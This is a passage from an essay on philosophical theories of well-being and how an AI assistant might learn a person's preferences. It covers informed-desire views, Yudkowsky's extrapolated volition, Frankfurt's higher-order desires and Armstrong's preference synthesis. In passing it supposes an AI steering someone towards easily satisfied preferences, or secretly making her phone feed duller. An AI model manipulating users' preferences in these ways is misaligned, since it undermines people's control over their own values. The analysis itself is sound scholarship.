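Rosati also argued that the informed self may be too unlike the actual person to speak for her. For example, a woman might freely tell her friends their faults. Her informed self needs empathy that the woman lacks in order to understand how this feels to them, and will probably want her to be more tactful. But the woman doesn't care about her friends' discomfort, so she may not care what this kinder version of her wants either. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and learns that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed self would like her to order the pie.

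Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, makes a similar point with the example of David, who is miserable abroad and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. With full information, David might become a music fan and want his actual self to go. But the actual David may feel nothing when he hears music, and then it seems odd to call the festival good for him.

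Sobel replies to this kind of worry that parents say "try it, you might like it" without alienating anybody. Whether this helps David depends on how he would become a fan. If an evening at the festival would make him one, his informed self knows something about him that he hasn't found out yet. If he would become a fan only by knowing everything, the festival will bore him, and an informed self who was thinking about the actual David wouldn't send him.

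That answer relies on Railton's extra step, which Shemmer thinks is unfinished because Railton gives no standard for how the informed self should adjust her own wishes to suit someone with different tastes and abilities. She might want her actual self to suffer. Requiring her to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because being benevolent means wanting what is good for someone, and Railton is trying to define what is good for someone. In Shemmer's example, the informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the facts permit but don't require. She may want her actual self to convert too, although it would be unreasonable for her actual self to do so.

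This is a serious gap in a definition of well-being. It matters less for an assistant, which could add the mild normative assumption that Ana's informed self wishes her well.

Rosati also worried that starting from a person's current motives leaves no room to ask what kind of person to be. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, answers that a person's ideals are among those motives. Ana's informed self would then take into account her wish not to feel the pull of the phone.

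### Where reflection ends

Even if a fully informed self is possible and benevolent, a person may have more than one. Suppose Ana could learn what a year of early nights and a year of late nights are like. If she tries the early nights first, she may take up running at dawn and later find the late nights a waste. If she starts with the late nights, she may make close friends online at midnight and then find the early nights lonely. She ends up with the same information either way, but her desires depend on the order. David Velleman argued more generally in 1988 that nobody can know everything, so making a person know everything would mean altering her psychology, and many different alterations could achieve this.

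Railton recognises this problem. He argues that we can often say how one new fact would change a desire, as with Lonnie and the milk, and that a long series of such changes could lead to the fully informed self. This works only if the order of the changes doesn't affect the result, which he calls "a big 'if'". He also observes that people with similar beliefs tend to have similar desires, so specifying all of someone's beliefs might determine most of her desires. But if two people began with different tastes, their desires could differ as much as before once they had learned the same facts, and there is little evidence about how full information would change anyone.

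*Well-Being and Changing Preferences* describes a harder case, in which what someone prefers depends on the life they lead. If you marry, you will develop exacting ideas about marriage and wish you had stayed single, but if you stay single, you will have laxer standards and wish you had married. Neither life therefore gives you a stable point of view from which to compare the two.

A defender can accept that reflection sometimes leads to more than one result. Railton says that if several sets of wants appeal equally to the informed self, several lives are equally good for the person. A commenter on Gwern's post suggests that when some informed versions of a person recommend one life and others recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable. Ana's assistant could then act only on what every route of reflection supports. This is sensible, but may leave the assistant with little to act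 on, as Bernheim and Rangel's rule did.

### Settling for less than full information

Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply only to full information, and that she might accept a version limited to what the person is capable of knowing. Fumagalli's defence relies on a similar restriction. He treats full information and unlimited cognitive ability as an extreme and untenable ideal, and sets aside Sobel's and Rosati's objections because they concern that ideal. He defines informed preferences as those a person can form from accurate information and considered judgement. On his view, these preferences may be incompletely informed and even partly inconsistent, and satisfying them is what makes her life go well.

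Like Hausman, he denies that any of this requires an inner rational agent. When a person's valuations vary with how the options are presented, an economist can still work out a range. Someone who would pay $3 for a mug in one setting and $7 in another shouldn't pay $10, whichever setting better reveals what they want.

For Ana, this might mean an accurate clock, the truth about how she feels after a short night and a few weeks' experience of going to bed earlier. She would still be recognisably herself, but somebody would have to decide when she knows enough. Fumagalli says that the amount of information required may justifiably vary with the person and the choice, but an assistant that decided when to stop informing Ana could affect what she ended up wanting.

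Enoch's worry also applies to Fumagalli's defence of the conditions, which rests partly on the claim that satisfying well-informed, consistent preferences tends to make people better off. If being better off just means having those preferences satisfied, the claim is true by definition and gives no reason to choose these conditions over others. Fumagalli also gives examples that avoid this circularity, such as people whose false beliefs keep them from their own goals. These examples make a good case for correcting false beliefs, but a weaker one for the claim that informed preferences constitute a person's welfare.

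### Coherent extrapolated volition

In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of the idealised view as a goal for a very powerful AI. His essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* starts from a choice between two boxes, one of which contains a diamond. You guess that the diamond is in box A and decide to take that box, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for the sense in which you want box B.

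Yudkowsky then extends this from one mistaken guess to everything humanity might want. The AI would predict what people would wish if they knew more, thought faster, were "more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". The third condition brings in meta-preferences. The fourth means that the AI should account for how people change their minds by living and arguing with one another, as well as by reflecting alone. He hoped to avoid making the moral opinions of the programmers, or of the present day, permanent in a machine that might last a long time, and to give people less reason to fight over who controlled it.

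Yudkowsky names three problems that could arise in predicting what a single person would want after reflection. Spread is how unpredictable the person's volition is, as when Ana's reflection could end with either the runners or the midnight friends. Muddle is conflict within the volition, as in the marriage example. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. Ana would easily understand why her informed self wanted the phone in the kitchen, but she might be baffled by advice to leave her job and move to an island.

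The AI is supposed to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree, giving more weight to strong wishes than to faint ones. Yudkowsky wanted it to need less agreement to avoid an action than to carry out a specific plan, so that a warning from people's wiser selves would count even if those selves could not agree on what to do. He meant this arrangement as a starting point, which the AI would replace if people's extrapolated wishes favoured something else.

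Gwern points out that criticisms of fully informed selves may also apply to Yudkowsky's proposal. A commenter replies that Yudkowsky uses such selves to find out which moral view to follow, without defining a good life as whatever they would choose. This avoids some of the objections to Railton's definition but not the problem of order, because the AI still has to predict where reflection leads, and different routes may lead to different moral views.

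It is also unclear whether people's preferences after full reflection would agree on much. Two religious communities that each became better informed and more like the people they wished to be might end up further apart. An AI that does little where they disagree still favours whatever would happen otherwise. If it already controls something people need, it has to arrange it somehow, like the cafeteria director.

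Critics have also asked whose wishes should count. Yudkowsky included only humans, reasoning that if people would care about animals after reflection, the AI would act on that concern. Adrià Moret (2023), in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, argues for including the interests of all sentient beings directly, since otherwise the treatment of non-humans depends on what humans would want.

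The most basic difficulty is that to predict what Ana would want if she thought faster, the AI has to separate her wants from her mistakes, which, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, it can't do from her behaviour alone. If it started from the explanation with the signs reversed, better thinking would take it further from what she wants. Yudkowsky's formula includes the condition that the AI extrapolate people as they would wish it to, but it needs some way of extrapolating them before it can find out what that is. He later wrote that the proposal was too complicated to try with the first powerful AI anyone built. (Armstrong avoids long reflection altogether, partly because it might carry people far from anything they now value.)

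### A quarter of an hour of reflection

A much smaller version of the idea is to help people think before a machine learns from them. *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2025) tested this with 30 people. In the main study, 21 participants taught a system what they meant by "respectful" behaviour. They watched a simulated agent gather apples on a small grid where each of four agents owned an orchard, and explained whether it had behaved respectfully. The language model GPT-3.5 then guessed which features they were using and suggested others to consider. Participants said whether these mattered to them and could revise their explanations. Finally, they commented on an example that was hard for the model to classify. The dialogue took 16 minutes on average.

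The language model used the whole conversation to predict how each participant would judge new examples. Blair and colleagues compared this model with a version that was given people's judgements and explanations but no reflective exchange. In the other study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident.

| | Respectful behaviour | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
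| Participants | 21 | 9 |
| Language model with reflective dialogue | 68% | 65% |
| Language model without it | 59% | 53% |
| Small neural network trained on 30 of the person's own answers | 59% | 79% |

The scores for respectful behaviour are adjusted so that guessing would get 50%. The dialogue helped in both studies, but the second gain is uncertain because there were only nine participants, and its 95% interval runs from 4 to 27 percentage points. For the car, a simple network that learned from more of each person's answers did considerably better than the dialogue. Reflection was most useful where people had few examples to give and meant different things by the same word. One participant cared only whether the agent stayed in its own orchard, while three others each considered seven features.

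After the model's suggestions, 7 of the 21 participants revised their explanations, and several said in interviews that the examples or suggestions had changed their idea of respect. This makes the improvement harder to interpret. Participants gave the answers used for scoring right after the dialogue, so the model's predictions may have improved because the dialogue included people's explanations of what they already thought, or because it included the conversation that changed their views. The order problem could arise here too, since different suggestions might have led the same person to a different idea of respect.

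A conversation like this could give Ana some of what her informed self would know. She might realise that she stays up to have a free hour, and that she had never considered having one at six. The conversation could also correct a false belief about how much sleep she gets. But it can't show her what a month of early nights is like, and she may change her mind by midnight about a view she reached in fifteen minutes. To learn more, the assistant could help her try the early nights and then ask her again, at noon and at midnight, whether she prefers them.

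## Meta-preferences and the desires a person endorses

Even without becoming better informed, Ana has an opinion about her own desires. She wishes she didn't feel the pull of the phone. Some philosophers think this wish is a better guide to what she really cares about than the pull is, because it shows which desires she endorses. An assistant that followed this view would serve those desires and give the others little or no weight.

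### Frankfurt's addicts

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave this idea its best-known form in 1971, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Teaching notes from Pomona College set out his definitions:

- A first-order desire is a desire to do something. Ana wants to scroll, and she also wants to sleep.
- A person's will is the first-order desire that moves her to act. At eleven o'clock, Ana's will is her desire to scroll.
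- A second-order desire is a desire to have a certain first-order desire.
- A second-order volition is a desire that a certain first-order desire be one's will.

Frankfurt's example of a second-order desire without a volition is a doctor who treats addicts and wants to know what their craving feels like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it.

Frankfurt then compares three addicts. The unwilling addict hates his addiction and wants to act on his desire to stay off the drug, but the craving is too strong. He can sensibly say that the force moving him is not his own. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and wouldn't want to lose it. The third addict has never considered which of his desires he wants to act on. Frankfurt calls him a "wanton", and says that animals and small children are wantons too.

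Ana could be like any of the three, and her phone log would look the same. If she is unwilling, an assistant that follows the desires people endorse should help her put the phone down. If she is willing, it should leave her alone, however strong her desire to use the phone is. If she has no view about her desires, there is no endorsement to follow, and the assistant has to use some other method.

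Frankfurt's subject in 1971 was freedom, but he later drew conclusions about what people really want. Frankfurt (2005), in *Taking Ourselves Seriously*, imagines having a sudden desire to kill the son he loves. The desire is real, but he doesn't really want to kill his son, and the desire gives him no reason to do it, not even a weak one. In his view, merely having a desire gives a person the problem of whether to accept it as his own. If he rejects it, he gives it no place among his priorities.

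An assistant that treated Ana's urge in this way would give her enjoyment of the phone no weight against her sleep. That seems right for a murderous impulse but rather harsh for an urge to watch videos for an hour.

### Ranking the rankings

The notation for ordinary preferences can also express preferences about preferences. With two options and no ties, Ana can have only two orderings:

R₁: sleep ≻ scrolling

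R₂: scrolling ≻ sleep

At eleven she has R₂ but would rather have R₁. If ≻* stands for her ranking of the orderings themselves, then

R₁ ≻* R₂

A willing Ana also has R₂, but she ranks R₂ ≻* R₁. An Ana who has never thought about it has R₂ but doesn't rank the orderings.

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey proposed a formal version in *Preference among Preferences* (1974). He took preferences to hold between propositions. "Ana prefers sleep to scrolling" is itself a proposition, so it can appear on either side of a preference:

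(sleep ≻ scrolling) ≻ (scrolling ≻ sleep)

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen ranked whole preference orderings. He thought one ordering per person was not enough to describe people who act from duty or commitment as well as from taste. Someone might have one ordering that reflects her own interests and another that reflects her moral views, and rank the second above the first.

For Ana's two options, Jeffrey's version and Sen's are equivalent. They differ once she can also read a novel. Jeffrey's formula doesn't mention the novel, whereas Sen's approach compares complete orderings of all three options. There are six such orderings, and 720 ways to rank them. Nobody has opinions that detailed, but even a few comparisons between orderings could help an assistant. If Ana can't bring herself to prefer sleep to everything else, she may still think that preferring the novel to scrolling would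 be an improvement.

It is harder than it looks to explain why anyone would disapprove of a preference while she has it. In Jeffrey's theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, the value of a proposition is the average value of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose Ana has a 90% chance of sleeping tonight if she prefers sleep when the time comes, and a 10% chance if she prefers scrolling. As before, scrolling is worth 4 and rest is worth 6, but at eleven she counts the rest as only 3. (At noon she halves both, which doesn't affect the comparison.)

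| | Value of preferring sleep | Value of preferring scrolling |
|---|---|---|
| Judged at noon | 0.9 × 6 + 0.1 × 4 = 5.8 | 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 4 = 4.2 |
| Judged at eleven | 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 4 = 3.1 | 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 4 = 3.9 |

If Ana cares only about what happens tonight, she will approve of whichever preference she has at the time. At noon she prefers sleep to scrolling and wants to have that preference, but at eleven at night she prefers scrolling and is glad that she does. If she wishes at eleven that she didn't prefer scrolling, then either she also cares about something else, such as future nights or not being the sort of person who can't leave a phone alone, or she has only an urge to scroll and not a preference in Hausman's sense of a ranking that takes everything into account.

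So it matters when Ana has the wish. If she has it only at noon, she may just be restating her noon preference for sleep, and the assistant faces the same conflict between her noon and midnight preferences that Bernheim and Rangel's rule could not resolve. If she also has it with the phone in her hand, the assistant has learned something new.

Either way, the wish has to be sincere. People say they would like to want healthier things partly because it sounds good, just as they overstate how often they go to church. It would be better evidence if Ana had made an effort to act on her wish, for example by setting her screen to black and white to make the feed less tempting.

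### Four things called meta-preferences

The word "meta-preference" covers several kinds of attitude, and an assistant could satisfy one while ignoring another.

| What the preference is about | What Ana might want | What would satisfy it |
|---|---|---|
| Which desires to have | To find the feed boring | The pull fades |
| Which desire to act on | To go to bed when she is tired, whatever else she feels | She goes to bed, even if the pull is as strong as ever |
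| Which rules her choices should obey | Not to be swayed by which app is on the first screen | She makes the same choices when the layout changes |
| How to learn, combine or change her preferences | For the assistant to trust what she says at breakfast, and never to alter the feed secretly | The assistant works in that way |

Secretly making the feed duller might grant Ana's wish to find it boring, but only by breaking her rule about how the assistant may change her. And if she always scrolled until one, however the apps were arranged, she would be following her rule about layout perfectly. (Experimenters have measured how much people want their choices to obey such rules, and Armstrong turns some meta-preferences into weights in a utility function.)

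Changing a desire on purpose may also be harder than changing behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Elijah Millgram's example of a car salesman who makes himself want the useless extras his company sells, because this helps him sell them. When he loses the job, the dealer offers him a car with all the extras. He remembers why he came to want them and decides not to act on the desire. Millgram concludes that it was never a genuine desire. An assistant that trained Ana to like early nights might also fail to give her a genuine desire for them, unless she found something in them to like, such as a quiet hour before the children wake up.

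### Another desire in the queue

Ana might also think she is too hard on herself and wish she minded the scrolling less. If her original wish counts for more than the urge because it is a desire about a desire, then this new wish should count for more than the original one, and there is no obvious place to stop.

Frankfurt recognised this regress in 1971. He thought that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from endlessly forming desires about their desires, but that they can stop without being arbitrary. When someone commits herself decisively to one of her first-order desires, he argued, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question.

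Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order desire is still just a desire, so adding one to a conflict only increases "the number of contenders". A person might not care which of her second-order desires wins, in which case she is a wanton one level up. And if a decisive commitment settles the matter, the second-order desire adds nothing, because she could just as well commit herself directly to going to bed.

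This objection to relying on levels alone seems decisive. An assistant that always followed Ana's highest-level desire would put a passing thought about her own character ahead of something she had wanted for years. Hardly anyone has fourth-level desires, so in practice the assistant would soon reach the highest one, but a desire doesn't gain special authority just because the person has none above it.

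Watson distinguishes wanting something from valuing it. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his racquet into his opponent's face without thinking there is anything good about doing so. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, "in a cool and non-self-deceptive moment", as making for a good and defensible life. Watson thinks that people usually begin by asking what is worth doing, and not which of their desires they want to act on. If Ana judges that an early night is worth more than another hour of videos, her reasons for that judgement are also reasons to want to act on her desire for sleep. This second-order volition follows from her judgement and gets its authority from it.

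The assistant should then ask Ana what she thinks is worth doing with her evening, and whether she sees any value in the scrolling. Watson compares two men who give up sex. One decides a celibate life will be more fulfilling, but still thinks he is losing something. The other believes his desires are the work of the devil, so he thinks he is losing nothing. If Ana values her hour online a little, she loses something if a lock blocks it, and the assistant should try to find her a free hour elsewhere.

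Watson himself points out that a desire can affect someone's judgement while it lasts. At eleven at night Ana may sincerely believe that the next video is worth watching, and by breakfast she may find this absurd. Relying on her cool moments would mean accepting her judgement at breakfast. But at breakfast she may have forgotten how much a free hour means at the end of a long day, as in the argument that people appreciate a reward properly only when it is in front of them.

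A person's action can also be fully her own even when she doesn't think it is the best thing to do. Watson later conceded that someone may freely do what she does not value most, according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. Ana might spend a Friday night watching silly videos, knowing that it isn't the best use of her time and not minding. She would dislike an assistant that always held her to her considered values.

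### Wholeheartedness

In *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Peeters (2016) traces how Frankfurt's reply to Watson changed over several decades. In 1988 Frankfurt admitted that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", and compared such commitment to checking a sum. Someone who has added up a column of figures twice and got the same answer can reasonably stop, because she has no conflicting results and expects none. Ana can likewise stop examining her desires when she finds no conflict among them and doesn't expect to find one by looking further.

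By 1992 Frankfurt no longer thought a decision was enough and relied instead on what he called satisfaction, the absence of any tendency to change one's condition. Satisfaction isn't a further desire, so it doesn't need another desire to endorse it, which avoids the regress. In the 2005 lecture he calls a person wholehearted when the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by, and nothing at any higher level conflicts with it.

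A workable rule for an assistant is to keep asking Ana until her answers stop changing. If she says the same thing at noon, at midnight and at breakfast for several weeks, and doesn't wish the scrolling bothered her less, the assistant can reasonably act on her answer and lock the phone.

Ana may turn out to be torn, though. She might want to be both more disciplined and more easy-going. Levine's *Freedom of the will or freedom from the will?* quotes Frankfurt's 1971 description of an extreme case, in which the person becomes a "helpless bystander to the forces that move him". Ana is hardly in that state, but she has no wholehearted desire for the assistant to serve. The assistant should probably stick to measures she can easily undo, and not pick a side for her.

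A more worrying problem is that Ana could become wholehearted in either direction. Frankfurt says that people can accept their desires "in weary resignation" as well as with approval. If Ana gave up and stopped minding her late nights, she would count as a wholehearted scroller. An assistant whose goal was to make her wholehearted could weaken either the urge or the wish, and weakening the wish might well be easier. Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, observes that Frankfurt's interest shifted from freedom and responsibility to an ideal of psychic health. Having no such conflicts may be healthy, but that doesn't determine which desire should give way.

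The philosopher David Velleman doubts that disowning a conflicting desire is healthy. Peeters recounts his argument, which uses a patient of Freud's known as the Rat Man, who both loved and hated his father. In Velleman's view, the patient fell ill because he disowned the hatred, which is roughly what Frankfurt recommends to people with conflicting desires. Frankfurt replied that a person can reject a desire without hiding it from himself. This is a fair reply, and it suggests that if Ana asks an assistant to lock her phone, the assistant can keep it locked and still ask her what she misses.

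### Where the wish came from

Frankfurt doesn't think it matters how someone came to have a desire. People make a desire their own by identifying with it, whether or not they caused it. He accepts that a person's inner harmony might result from causes outside her control, or from blind chance. This is reasonable in one respect, since every desire has a history. For example, natural selection presumably explains why people want to go on living, and nobody thinks this makes the desire less theirs.

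Suppose Ana grew up hearing that a good mother needs no time to herself, and now wishes she didn't want any. If she is wholehearted about this, Frankfurt's view implies that she doesn't really want a free hour, and an assistant that followed his view would help her get rid of the desire for one. The assistant would then serve the people who taught her to feel this way at least as much as it served her.

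People also adapt their preferences to what they can get, like the fox who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour. The usual test for such a preference is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. This test fails if her standards have adapted too. Ana may have gone without free evenings for so long that she now thinks it childish to want them.

Watson says that people can be as detached from the demands of their upbringing as from their appetites. Someone may feel a strong aversion to divorce because of how she grew up, while seeing no justification for staying married. Any guilt she feels about leaving doesn't show that she values the marriage. Ana's regret at breakfast might be guilt of this kind, so the assistant could ask whether she would defend the standard by which she condemns her late nights, and whether she would apply it to a friend with a similar job and children.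 These questions would expose some standards she has taken from others, but not those she has learned to defend.

Edelman, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Full-Stack Alignment* that meta-preferences are one of several attempts to repair the preference framework that all have to bring in standards from outside it. A list of Ana's preferences and meta-preferences, for example, doesn't show which of them resulted from pressure. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to distinguish changes in values that a person would endorse on reflection from drift caused by outside pressure or manipulation.

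The assistant itself puts pressure on Ana. Every reminder at half past ten implies that staying up is a failing, and after a year of them she may wish more strongly than ever that she didn't do it. The assistant shouldn't treat that stronger wish as independent confirmation that it was right. It could at least record what she thought before the reminders began and show her how her views have changed.

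### Huckleberry Finn

In the cases so far, the endorsed desire at least looked like the better one. The best-known exception is in Mark Twain's *The Adventures of Huckleberry Finn* (1884). Huck, a white boy in the slave-owning South, is travelling down the Mississippi with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in because Jim is someone else's property. At one point he sets out to do it, but when he meets men hunting for runaways, he lies to protect Jim. When he faces the choice again later, he thinks of how kind Jim has been to him and decides to help him, even though he believes he will go to hell for it. *Being true to your true self* (Oxford University Press, 2015) retells this scene.

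Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, uses the story to show how sympathy can conflict with a bad morality. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, use it against theories that identify a person's real self with her reflective reason or her higher-order volitions. Acting against one's judgement is called akrasia, and usually means doing something worse than one thinks one should. Huck's case is the inverse, because he acts against his judgement and does the right thing. If his principles were his real self, his kindness to Jim would be a lapse, yet most readers think it is the best thing about him.

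Arpaly and Schroeder propose that an action reflects on a person to the extent that the beliefs and desires behind it are integrated into her whole personality. They are well integrated if they are deep and don't conflict with other deep attitudes, whether or not she endorses them. Scanlon reaches a related conclusion, that a person's spontaneous reactions belong to him as much as his policy of correcting them. His example is a husband who never spontaneously considers how his plans will affect his wife, but knows this and reminds himself to. She might appreciate the effort and still wish he thought of her feelings without a reminder.

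Frankfurt has a better answer to this case than Watson. A second-order volition need not be a moral judgement, so Huck can want his friendship for Jim to move him even though he thinks it wicked. His decision to go to hell looks very much like a wholehearted commitment. Watson's theory depends on what Huck judges to be good, and on that point his conduct plainly conflicts with his conscience. But the earlier episode, in which Huck lies to the men, is difficult for Frankfurt too. Huck hasn't decided in favour of his sympathy. He just finds that he can't give Jim up, and he feels bad afterwards.

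Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, objects to the usual reading of the novel, in which Huck cares deeply about Jim. That reading makes it hard to explain why Huck goes along with Tom Sawyer's elaborate games in the last chapters while Jim is a captive. Clarke takes the story to show why people need conscious moral deliberation to overcome bad assumptions, since Huck's sympathy was too unreliable to overcome them alone.

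Readers may also side with Huck's sympathy because they share it. A post on The Experimental Philosophy Blog speculates that people don't judge someone's true self by that person's second-order desires. The urges people reject on reflection are usually urges to do something bad, so it is easy to conclude that an urge is foreign to them because they reject it. But Huck rejects a good urge, and readers count it as part of him. If this is right, a developer who thinks sleep is good for people will tend to see Ana's wish for an early night as expressing her true self, whatever the facts about her.

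Ana's urge could be more like Huck's than it appears. Suppose she considers late-night chatting a waste of time and wishes she had no taste for it, but most of the messages she answers after eleven come from a friend whose marriage is breaking up. Locking the phone would then enforce her principle but let down someone she loves. To find out, the assistant would have to consider more than her bedtime and her opinion of it. If she also rings the friend on Sundays and worries when she doesn't hear back, the urge is part of something that matters a great deal to her. If it appears only on the sofa with one app, and she forgets it whenever she stays somewhere else, it is probably closer to the habit that kept people eating stale popcorn at the cinema.

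## Building a person's preferences instead of discovering them

An assistant that considers Ana's friend, her sleep and her opinion of her own urges still has to weigh them against each other. Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the proof that any goal fits any behaviour, doubts that Ana has one correct set of weights for the assistant to find. In his *Research Agenda v0.9* (2019), he proposes that an AI should construct a utility function for her from her many small preferences. The AI's designers would openly state the assumptions they make.

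In the Future of Life Institute interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), Armstrong calls human values contradictory, changeable, manipulable and underdefined. He thinks the first three problems are relatively easy. An AI can look for compromises between contradictory wishes, work with a person's preferences as they stand in one week, and limit its own influence on the person's answers. The fourth is harder, because many situations don't fit the categories people think in. If an elected leader starts acting like a dictator, a citizen could see this as tyranny, which people should resist, or as ordinary politics, which they should put up with until the next election. Someone who has never faced such a case has no preference about it yet, and the one they form may depend on what they hear first.

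### Why there may be nothing exact to find

In January 2020 Armstrong ranked the *Star Wars* films from best to worst. He had no such ranking beforehand, so he started from a few clear comparisons, used whatever criteria came to mind for the rest, and removed the cycles among his comparisons. He thought that on another day, or in another mood, he would have produced a substantially different order. But *The Empire Strikes Back* would probably have come near the top on any day, and *The Phantom Menace* near the bottom.

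He thinks values in general are like this. In the comments on *Synthesising divergent preferences*, a post that works through an example from population ethics, he says he is "entirely convinced" that people have no true values to discover. Any method for working out someone's values needs her behaviour, what goes on in her head, and a list of assumptions. Different assumptions lead to different values. The only guide for choosing them is her own meta-preferences, which are also contradictory and incomplete.

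Wei Dai, who has written many critical comments on Armstrong's proposals, replied that this describes philosophy today, and that philosophy might improve. Armstrong answered that progress doesn't always make things simpler. For example, Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop, which made the theory of computation more complicated.

This is a fair reply, but it only shows that future philosophy might support Armstrong. He hasn't proved that nobody could ever justify one list of assumptions over all the others. The film ranking supports the weaker claim that some of a person's comparisons are firm and others aren't, so anyone who wants a complete ranking has to add something. That is enough for his proposal.

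### Partial preferences

Armstrong builds a person's preferences from partial preferences. These are comparisons inside someone's mental model of a situation, which vary one thing and hold the rest fixed. In his example, someone going to the cinema would rather bring a friend than go alone. Her model contains the film, herself and the friend. Almost everything else in the universe could be different without affecting the comparison, so an AI can't infer from it what she would want in general.

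*One-step hypothetical preferences* has a formal version. A model contains variables, such as whether Ana is asleep at midnight, and a judgement J compares two sets of possible values for them. If A and B are two such sets, then

J(A, B) = −J(B, A)

The sign shows which option Ana prefers, and the size shows how strongly. When she thinks about tomorrow, she may judge sleep better than scrolling, with a strength of 3. When she thinks about how she wants to spend the next two hours, she may judge scrolling better, with a strength of 4. Each judgement is consistent within its own model, and the contradiction appears only when someone combines the models.

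People's judgements can also reverse from one day to the next, as when the woman with an important meeting switched from coffee to tea. Armstrong treats such reversals as conditional preferences, but a commenter on the post worried that designers will miss the conditions in harder cases.

Armstrong acknowledges that his decision to look for preferences in mental models is itself a normative assumption. This assumption gets around the theorem about behaviour because two people could act identically while making different comparisons in their heads. He also thinks it fits how people lie, since someone who knowingly misstates what she wants can tell that her words don't match what she is thinking.

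The AI then has to know what a thought is about, which philosophers call the symbol grounding problem. Armstrong wants to test interpretations of thoughts by what they predict. If researchers think a pattern of brain activity represents hunger, it should help them predict that the person will eat. If it predicts sex instead, they have labelled it wrongly. Likewise, a pattern in Ana's brain that seems to represent "phone" might predict that she will talk about being alone at last. The AI would then have reason to think that what she values is the solitude.

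Few real concepts have sharp boundaries, and Armstrong doesn't require them to. He relies on what he calls a web of connotations, the other things that normally come with a concept. A cinema, for example, is usually dark and has seats and a projector. An open stretch of the Sahara at noon has none of these, so it is plainly not a cinema, even if nobody can define one exactly.

### Short questions

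At any moment Ana is thinking about very little of what matters to her. To fill in the rest, Armstrong uses one-step hypotheticals, which are short questions or other small events that would lead her to make a comparison she isn't making now. He counts the judgement she would make if a given question were the first she met in, say, a week. The AI would usually estimate her reaction from what it knows about her, rather than ask her.

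The questions have to be short because a long conversation can create preferences as well as reveal them. An AI trying to both learn and satisfy Ana's preferences might steer her towards ones that are easy to satisfy. Armstrong still wants to include unfamiliar subjects, such as whether a newly discovered tribe of Neanderthals should have human rights. When a reader asked whether such questions uncover hidden preferences or force people to make something up, he said they do a bit of both. The answers would sometimes contradict each other, but he expects the contradictions to form patterns.

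Armstrong (2019), in *A small example of one-step hypotheticals*, imagines asking someone what they would pay for a small violin. The answers vary with the time of day and with whether the question mentions that the violin is handmade. An AI could average the answers. It could also try to determine whether the morning or the evening answers represent the person better, and whether the person really cares about handmade things or just responds warmly to the word. The person's meta-preferences would help settle both questions.

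In practice the AI could ask only one or two questions before the person's attitude to the violin changed. Armstrong regards later answers as tainted, but a commenter pointed out that people usually think their opinions improve when they consider a subject for longer. An hour of questions about her evenings may help Ana notice something true about them, or it may lead her to adopt the questioner's view. Armstrong gives up some of that insight to avoid the questioner's influence, which makes sense when the questioner is a powerful AI with an interest in the answer.

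Some answers also combine several preferences. *Simple and composite partial preferences* gives the example of whether people should risk their lives to save a medieval relic from a French cathedral. The answer draws on the relic's history, the people who would miss it, and the view that a 10% chance of ten deaths is about as bad as one certain death. Armstrong wants the AI to break such answers into their parts, because otherwise it would mistake a chain of reasoning for a single preference.

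### From comparisons to a utility function

Next, the AI groups similar comparisons and generalises from them. It might infer from the cinema trip and others like it that the person likes company when she watches films. It then has to put the different preferences on a common scale and give each a weight. *Relative exchange rate between preferences* proposes copying the trade-offs people actually make rather than deciding in advance what they should be.

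Armstrong's *Full toy model for preference learning* shows the arithmetic with an imaginary robot that sorts red cubes and blue eggs into bins. For a cube, the robot prefers the right bin to the floor with weight 12, the floor to the wrong bin with weight 12, and the right bin to the wrong bin with weight 20. These don't quite fit together, because the first two imply a gap of 24 between the bins. The AI chooses values that come as close as possible to all three, with stronger preferences counting for more. If the floor is worth 0, the right bin is worth 10.46 and the wrong one −10.46, a gap of 20.92.

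The same approach is simpler for Ana, who has two preferences that pull in opposite directions. Suppose her answers over a week give rest an average weight of 3 and scrolling an average weight of 4. Score each evening from 0 to 1 for how well it satisfies each preference, and add:

U = 3 × rest + 4 × scrolling

If an early night scores 3 for a woman and scrolling on her phone until 1 a.m. scores 4, scrolling ranks higher. The scores leave out her wish not to feel drawn to it.

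In Armstrong's scheme, a meta-preference raises or lowers the weights of the preferences below it. The toy robot's meta-preference that only the bins should matter has weight 2, so it subtracts 2 from the weight of every preference about anything else. This eliminates the robot's two weak preferences about the conveyor belt. The same rule gives the following results for Ana's wish.

| Strength of Ana's wish not to want the phone | Weight of rest | Weight of scrolling | Which evening scores higher |
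|---|---|---|---|
| No such wish | 3 | 4 | Scrolling until one |
| Weak (0.4) | 3 | 3.6 | Scrolling until one |
| Strong (2) | 3 | 2 | Early night |

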